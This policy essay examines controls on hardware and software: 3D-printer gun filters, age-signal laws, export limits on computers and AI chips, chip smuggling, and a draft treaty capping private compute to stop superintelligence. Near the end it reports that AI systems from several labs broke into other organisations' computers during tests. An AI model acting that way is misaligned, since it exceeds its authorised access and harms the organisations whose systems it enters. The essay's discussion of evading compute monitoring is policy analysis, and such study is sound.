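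According to Fortune (2026), the detection software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject anything similar. An engineering professor likened it to an app that identifies a tree from a photograph. Print instructions are normally a finite list of movements, so software can work out the shape they produce, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this. But the shape doesn't always show what the object is for. A spring housing or a bracket can fit a gun or a washing machine. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a pistol. A filter loose enough to allow drills also makes it easier for gun designers to disguise their parts.

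Even a fairly accurate filter would block many harmless objects, because most people who print things aren't making guns. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the filter catches 95 percent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else. Out of ten million jobs, it would stop 95 of the 100 gun parts and about 100,000 harmless objects, or more than 1,000 for each gun part caught. If it wrongly blocked only one harmless job in 10,000, it would still stop about ten harmless objects for each gun part caught. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable ones. The Public Safety Committee's staff found no existing performance standards for such software.

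The gun-control group Everytown, which sponsored the bill, wants to stop teenagers from downloading popular designs and printing them in their bedrooms. Even a filter that recognises only the most common files might well deter many of them. The June draft reflects this limited aim by barring regulators from requiring the filter to catch everything.

Opponents answer that making and selling guns without a licence is already illegal in California, and that, as with cracked floppy disks, one skilled person can bypass the restriction for everybody else. They also argue that printers lack the computing power to run the comparison themselves, so owners would have to send every design to the manufacturer. That would seriously reduce privacy for a company with an unreleased product or a patient printing a medical device. A printer would also stop working if its manufacturer closed the service.

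The duty falls on companies that make or sell printers. Large ones could develop a filter or license one. Fabbaloo expects that some smaller brands might leave New York, or that manufacturers might pay an outside service to check each file. Volunteers who only publish printer designs or firmware sell no printers, so neither sales ban applies to them directly. But Marlin, a popular open-source firmware for 3D printers, is licensed under version 3 of the General Public License, so a company that sells printers with Marlin has to let buyers install modified versions, including versions without the filter. Regulators would have to accept a filter that owners can remove, or companies that use Marlin would have to change firmware. The June draft would have required regulators to consider designs compatible with open-source printers, as long as they were equally hard to defeat. The final law leaves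 the question to the future standard.

### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives apps the information they need to refuse a task but does not directly make a device refuse anything. According to Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules* (2026), an operating system provider must ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account. The system then tells apps the user's age bracket, such as under 13 or over 18. The law does not require proof of age, so the bracket is reliable only if the person setting up the account enters the correct information.

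Apple, Google and Microsoft can comply because they already run accounts and app stores. The original law also covers anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose computer. Debian, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers around the world, has no owner and no central register of users. To comply, its volunteers would have to add an age question to the installer, store the answer on each machine and write an interface through which apps could request the user's age bracket. They would also have to work out which of them was the legal "provider", who could be fined up to $7,500 per affected child for intentional violations. Any user could then remove the question and share the altered version. ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) observes that an age signal assumes an identifiable operator whom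 the state can hold to account.

After complaints from Linux developers and the EFF, Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, proposed amending it through AB 1856, which would exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. CyberInsider (2026) reports that AB 1856 passed the Senate 39 to 0 on 26 August and the Assembly 69 to 0 the next day. It then went to the governor. In California, a bill becomes law without a signature unless the governor vetoes it.

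The exemption would free Debian from these duties, but it is less clear how it applies to a company that builds a product on open-source code, a question the EFF raised in May. Tom's Hardware (2026) gives the example of SteamOS, a Linux-based system for gaming devices that comes with Valve's proprietary game shop. Valve might still have to collect ages even though much of the system is open-source.

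Legislators could allow this exemption because the age signal does not have to work on every computer. A child who might install Linux to avoid the question could more easily type in a false date of birth. The film studios could not have accepted a similar exemption from the broadcast flag, because one person with an unlocked receiver can copy a programme for everyone else.

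## Export limits on computers and AI chips

In the 1990s the US government limited exports of fast computers to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. The Commerce Department rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Companies needed a licence to export any machine rated above a limit that varied by destination.

Computers on sale soon exceeded the limits. At the start of 1993, exporting a computer rated above 12.5 MTOPS often required a licence, which Washington Monthly describes as the level of a common Intel 486 computer. By that summer, manufacturers were about to launch machines with up to 200 MTOPS. President Clinton raised the limit to 194 MTOPS in September, exactly the figure industry lobbyists had wanted, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*.

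Supercomputers had a separate, higher limit, which *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces over the next decade. From 1996, the main limits applied to about 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, Russia and India.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
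| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from early 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. For a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit stayed at 6 MTOPS, low enough to cover almost any PC.

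### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for ordinary buyers, in August 1999. The processor in the slowest model was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). That exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, which was only three and a half years old. Apple's head, Steve Jobs, announced that the government classed the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries. Apple then ran a television advertisement in which tanks surround the computer, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*.

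Steve Jobs exaggerated the limits on exporting Apple's G4. A company could sell one to a civilian in China if it notified the Commerce Department and no government department objected within ten days. Only sales to military buyers needed a licence from the start. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern, and only 141 of them needed a licence.

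Officials had foreseen the problem and announced a higher limit a month before the launch. But under a 1997 law, the President had to justify such a change to Congress and then wait six months, so for its first months the G4 still exceeded the limit in force.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a government sets a limit at *k* times the speed of an ordinary computer, and the speed of ordinary computers doubles every *T* years. Ordinary computers will reach the limit after log₂(*k*) doublings (the number of times you double 1 to get *k*), which takes *T* × log₂(*k*) years.

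The export figures give a rough value for *T*. A common computer built with 1990 technology ran at about 12.5 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. That is nine or ten doublings in 14 years, or one about every year and a half. At that rate, ordinary computers reach a limit set at eight times their performance in 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 years, and a limit set at 64 times their performance in 1.5 × 6 = 9 years. Making the limit eight times looser therefore only doubles the time it lasts.

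A government can keep raising the limit, and from July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review it every six months. Raising it spares the makers of ordinary computers, but each increase releases machines that the government considered too dangerous to export a few years earlier, and they are no less dangerous now. The F-22 fighter was designed on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, less than half as powerful as a G4 by this measure. In 1999 the administration told Congress that it could not find any level below which a computer had no significant military use, and it set the limit according to what it could still control.

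Lobbying also raised the limits faster than advances in technology justified. The President justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell computers rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them.

### Clusters and smuggling in the 1990s

A limit on individual machines is also less effective if buyers can link several smaller ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that by 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. In 2000 the limit for a single machine was still only 28,000 MTOPS. Experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department study in 2001 concluded that they could not match a true supercomputer. But in its last weeks the Clinton administration decided that there were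 no "meaningful or effective control measures" left for computer hardware, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. It kept the controls because the 1997 law required them.

Some machines also reached buyers the rules were meant to exclude. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine, the maximum allowed (GAO's *Export Controls* (1998)). The US government asked for the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing centre.

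In *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of its annual report on export controls, the Commerce Department said limits on mass-market computers were hard to enforce, but it had no particular concerns about the most advanced models, because a few companies made them in small numbers. In 2003 the government lifted most export controls on general-purpose processors, except on sales to military buyers in some countries and to states it accused of supporting terrorism.

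### The controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips used to train AI models. Its measure of chip performance, later named total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that reached 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training a large model requires many chips to work together.

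Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. Both were legal at the time, although the H800 kept most of the H100's computing speed. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis for its well-known R1 model, released in January 2025.

The department closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test for link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from getting around the limit with many small but powerful chips, much as clusters had defeated the rules of the 1990s. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below 2,400 and plenty of memory, which made it poor for training but good for running finished models.

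The new limit also covered a consumer product, as the old one had with the G4. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, and the company made a slightly slower version for China. Cheaper cards are well below the limit of 4,800. The mid-range RTX 4060 of 2023 has a TPP just under 1,000, about a fifth of the limit. If such cards double in speed every two and a half years, which is only an assumption, they will reach the limit after about six years (2.5 × log₂(5)).

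Two later rules dealt with countries through which chips might reach China. One was the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights, which also covered chips. It would have given most countries a default allowance of 790 million TPP each, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. Close allies would have had no cap. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and finished withdrawing it in November 2026.

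The rule of 19 November on renting computing power to Chinese companies replaced it. Earlier rules restricted the shipment of chips to China and to Chinese companies abroad, but a Chinese company could still rent them from a foreign data centre, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. By early 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a major customer of American cloud companies, according to an industry analyst in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

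A policy change can loosen these controls much faster than technological change can. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

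### Why so few firms matter

These controls are much more likely to work than a limit on ordinary PCs because only a few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. It needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. Each machine costs well over $100 million, and ASML has delivered only a few hundred, none of them to China. The Dutch government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018, but the licence expired before delivery and, after American pressure, the government did not renew it.

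A stage of supply with so few firms is a chokepoint, because a government that controls those firms can restrict sales to almost every buyer. The United States can control foreign firms through its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to Malaysia can therefore need a licence from Washington even if it never enters the United States.

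Chinese factories can still make AI chips with older machines by printing a pattern in several steps, though fewer of the chips work. A front company can also deceive a manufacturer about who the chips are for. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The longer the controls last, the more reason China has to build its own supply chain, which would weaken the chokepoint.

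### How many chips get through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they relied on public evidence such as press reports about sellers and shipments. The estimate supports the view that smuggling is large, but its range is too wide to show whether enforcement improves from one year to the next.

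Later figures are consistent with this, though they measure different things. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government tightened controls in April 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Figures from prosecutions are firmer than estimates, but they cover only the schemes that investigators have found.

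By May 2026, Washington had approved more chips for Chinese buyers than even the upper end of the CNAS range. If Nvidia had delivered those chips, the buyers would have received about six times as many under licence as the median estimate for a year's smuggling.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a little-known spin-off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and later became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reviewed trade records and found that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That is about 130,000 chips, assuming $35,000 for each chip and its share of a server.

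Buying so many chips does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled any. It rented much of its equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, and the rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged the company.

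The case shows how slowly the government can act even when there is one large, visible buyer. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

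By then the company was at the centre of a scandal. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned on 12 November, and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that China calls the spying accusation groundless. No court has ruled on it. Members of both parties in Congress criticised the Commerce Department for taking so long, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family affected his decisions. The department says it followed proper procedure.

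The effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said it would have almost no effect because the department had left out a footnote that extends a listing to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that another worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The department agrees and says that exporting any such chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department has also depended on help from other governments. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies.

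### Effects on Chinese AI

Chinese developers use far less computing power for training than the leading American companies. Epoch AI, a research group, found in January 2025 that the computation used to train leading Chinese language models had roughly tripled each year since late 2021, while elsewhere it had grown about fivefold a year. The largest Chinese models known by late 2026 used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or 25 times as many.

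The controls cannot explain the whole gap, because the slower growth that Epoch found began about a year before the first rule and American companies also have more money to spend. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. He had little to gain from saying this if it were untrue, since it suggests that American policy was working.

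The best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in ability in July 2026, despite a 25-fold gap in computation. Chinese developers have found ways to train more efficiently, and some may have copied the answers of American models. The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and reduced the number of customers they can serve, but have not stopped them from making models that compete with American ones.

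### Chips that report where they are

Some researchers and legislators want AI chips to have features that help verify they haven't been smuggled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and proposes that governments track them, partly by adding location checks to their firmware.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within four thousandths of a second, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because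 the network may be busy. The check also works only if nobody can copy the private key out of the chip.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have some form of location check before export, and exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. As of 1 December 2026, it had not become law. The Megaspeed scandal gave it new momentum, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating versions of its text, along with parts of three other chip bills, to attach to the annual defence bill. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some chip restrictions, but these may not include location checks. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

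A location check would make it harder to ship chips secretly from Malaysia to China, but would not reveal who is using a chip that stays in Malaysia. American inspectors had the same difficulty in the 1990s. GAO found that their visits could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner did with it, and China did not allow the visits for several years. Location checks could also reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged hidden controls in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a law requiring chips to report their location would make foreign buyers more suspicious.

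### New chips and the ones people already own

Export controls work best on new data-centre chips, partly because the stock of these chips is small and young. Epoch estimated that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of about 15 million Nvidia H100s, and that this total was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, half of the world's AI computing capacity is less than seven months old. A country whose supply was cut off would keep its existing chips, but these would soon be a small fraction of what everyone else had.

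The US government can sometimes regulate data-centre chips after they have been sold. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre that already has American chips may need permission before it starts renting large amounts of their computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The operator has good reason to comply because it will need more chips and spare parts.

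Ordinary computers are much harder to restrict. Microsoft says that more than a billion devices run Windows. Manufacturers sell roughly 250 million new PCs a year, and in 2024 they sold about 35 million separate graphics cards for desktops. Nobody keeps a register of who owns these machines, and most owners can keep using them for years without buying anything from the manufacturer.

If 100 million people own a card like the RTX 4060, their cards have a combined TPP of about six million H100s. The cards could not easily train a leading AI model together, because each has little memory and home Internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. But each card can run a small open-weight model or almost any ordinary program on its own. An export limit does not affect cards already in people's homes, and those cards would keep working even if all new production stopped.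 To control them, a government would have to restrict what its own citizens may own, as some proposals for domestic caps would do for large collections of AI chips.

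## Proposals to cap private computing power

Export controls don't limit how many chips a country's own citizens can own. Some people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task, want limits on ownership at home as well. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, and want governments to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. They accept that no government is ready to sign one.

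The United States and China would lead the coalition. A technical body would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, it could change the numerical limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

### Limits on training

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. For models that already exist when the treaty starts, the limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and some developers had published the weights. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could not stop people from using those models, but think they could prevent large modifications.

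The main limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train V3, and xAI used about 500 times the limit to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide margin because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Katalina's proposed capability thresholds have the same weakness.

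To get permission, a developer would have to give inspectors access to all the training code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would visit the site, and either country could refuse permission. An American company training a mid-sized model would therefore need the approval of Chinese officials, and vice versa. The coalition could allow exceptions, even above the main limit, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

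### Registering the chips

Governments can't enforce a limit on training if inspectors don't know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared building. Governments would have 120 days to find them all. After that, they would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Owners could scrap broken chips only under supervision.

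Private owners could keep large data centres where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them over the Internet. A weather service could keep a hundred chips on these terms, but inspectors would monitor them.

Inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the owner's declared jobs to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slower connections between chips, which would hinder training large models more than running finished ones. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

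The coalition would also track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even as the world's supply grows quickly, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Epoch estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 15 million H100s. If one percent of that capacity escaped registration and its owners could use it together at 40 percent of full speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in a year, roughly four times the number used to train Grok 4.

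Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The proposed limit is 16, so governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

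### Eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person, and explain why in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't claim to know that nine chips are dangerous, but they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They believe a limit that is too high would lead to everyone's death, while one that is too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. They add that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few private owners.

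This argument depends heavily on the view that superintelligence would be fatal. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or that a few extra chips would hardly change it, has much less reason to accept the limit. The argument would also justify a limit of four chips, or one, unless the burden on owners rises quickly as the limit falls.

Eight chips are still a powerful computer. Training might use 40 percent of an H100's 10^15 operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

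8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP a year

At that rate, the owner would need ten years to reach 10^24, where the draft's ban begins. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years. They assume twice as many chips, 50 percent use instead of 40, and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Together, these differences make training five times as fast. Their cluster would reach 10^22, the level at which a developer needs permission, in about a week. They acknowledge that they might have to lower their own limit to eight chips.

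### How better methods undermine the limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. If this continues, it will fall tenfold in about two years, and eight H100s running for a year will then be able to train a model as good as today's 10^24-FLOP models.

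Because the same computer could do more each year, a government would have to divide its chip limit by three every year to keep the same control over what people can train. A limit of 16 H100s would become about five after one year and less than one after three. The limits on computer speed in the 1990s, by contrast, had to rise because ordinary computers got faster.

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the required computation halved about every eight months. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. The table shows what these rates would mean, along with a much slower yearly gain of 1.2 times that might result from a successful ban on research. The last column uses the RTX 4060 gaming card, which has about a sixteenth of an H100's computing power.

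| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a tenfold gap | Time until a 16-chip limit would have to fall to one RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 13 years | 30 years |
| 1.8 times | 4 years | 9 years |
| 3 times | 2 years | 5 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |

The danger would probably arrive more slowly than this suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured improvement depends on training at large scale, and that small models have progressed far more slowly. An RTX 4060 also has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. And the ban's threshold of 10^24 is far below the frontier. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, it would take nearly eight years before eight H100s could train a model to match Grok 4 in a year. But the problem is clearly growing, and an unexpected breakthrough could make it worse. Scher and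 colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as hardware because, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if better methods kept spreading. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally wrong to try. They present the restriction on research as a way to avoid controlling everyone's PC.

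The restriction would cover research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the treaty. It could later extend beyond today's neural networks, since a new approach might need few chips or no specialised ones. Work on narrow applications could continue. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training code that developers submit.

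Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the plan to enforce. Researchers can test many ideas with runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, and can write the results down in a few pages. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people could also study existing language models for insights into how intelligence works and use them to invent more efficient methods. Secrecy would still slow progress, because researchers could not openly publish, recruit or build on one another's work.

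Scher and colleagues say that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control how people use it as well as how they train new models. Their draft concentrates on training because controls on use would be more invasive. But models may already have this ability. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, they said that AI could now automate research to build smarter AI, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

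In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also raise a more serious prior restraint problem than the encryption rules did, because it would apply to academic papers. A treaty would not solve this, because courts have followed the view of four Supreme Court justices in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits.

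### What people could still do at home

Almost all home computing would remain legal under the draft. A person could own any ordinary PC, write and share ordinary open-source software, and run AI models that were already public. The limit of 16 H100s equals the computing power of about 47 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, and the stricter limit of eight equals about 23.

Hobbyists could also adjust existing models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training an eight-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^19 operations. That is about 1/200 of the level at which the owner would need permission.

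The choice between eight and 16 chips matters more for the largest open-weight models. A compressed Kimi K3 needs at least 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes and could just about run it, but eight have only 640. The memory limit could also affect computers much slower than an H100. One version of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio desktop has 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use. Three of them working together might need registration, depending on how the treaty finally defines an AI chip.

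People in countries outside the treaty would face broader restrictions. Members could not sell them any advanced chip without the coalition's permission, even one unrelated to AI. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, or a finer one. Nearly all new PCs and smartphones contain such chips. The coalition might approve most of these sales, but it could also cut off a country's supply of ordinary computers.

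### Countries that refuse to join

A treaty that only cautious countries obey would not stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly all other countries into the treaty, since only members could buy AI chips. They propose sanctions against countries that still refuse, and more forceful action to disrupt their AI work if sanctions fail. Gathering chips into known buildings would also make them easier to disable if a member broke the treaty.

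This reply is fairly convincing for a small country that imports all its chips, but much less so for a nuclear power, which might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Four countries have built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues would regard even one similar failure to stop a country building superintelligence as comparable to a large nuclear war.

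The first problem is that one of the two proposed leaders doesn't want to join. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had just ordered officials to call AI in general "super intelligence," so he may not have meant the technical sense, but he also promised not to rein the technology in.

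### Training over many small sites

A group could try to evade the limit by dividing a training run among many small clusters. On the draft's assumptions, 24 clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 operations in a month if they lost no time exchanging data. The chips would cost about $12 million, which many companies could afford.

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, wherever they are. It also counts machines as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than home Internet. Slow connections make training harder, but in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 machines on three continents. Each machine had eight H100s, so each would have been within even Yudkowsky and Soares's limit. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is above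 the draft's threshold for monitoring but well below its threshold for a ban.

Linking the machines in this way without permission would be illegal, but inspectors might never notice. They would mainly have to catch the group buying its chips, or rely on someone to report it. A larger project would need more chips and more people, so it would be more likely to be exposed. The limit therefore works better against the huge runs behind the best models than against runs close to 10^24.

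### Abuse of monitoring

The coalition's inspectors would have access to companies' private data and know where the world's AI chips are, and governments would keep track of the researchers. A government could use these powers against political opponents or to favour a particular company. The draft also mentions chips that the two leading powers could switch off remotely. It would presume that anyone training a model above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, which would be harsh on an academic who exceeded the limits by mistake.

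Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the system. They propose narrow legal powers, oversight by more than one country and more transparency, and their draft treaty would restrict how inspectors copy or remove data. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power with hardly any public oversight. This is a good argument for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring to those who doubt it is coming or who live under a government that already spies on its critics. China would be one of the two countries in charge, which makes it hard to trust the treaty's safeguards against authoritarian abuse.

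### The Sanders-Casar bill

The leading American proposal would ban superintelligence but would not cap how many chips anyone may own. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. They base their case partly on incidents that summer in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts.

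*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no figure for chips or training computation. The definition covers any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. The press release also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, but its test of general ability is narrower, requiring AI to exceed human abilities across most domains. A system that equals humans at many tasks without surpassing them at most could therefore meet the summary's test of general ability but not the press release's.

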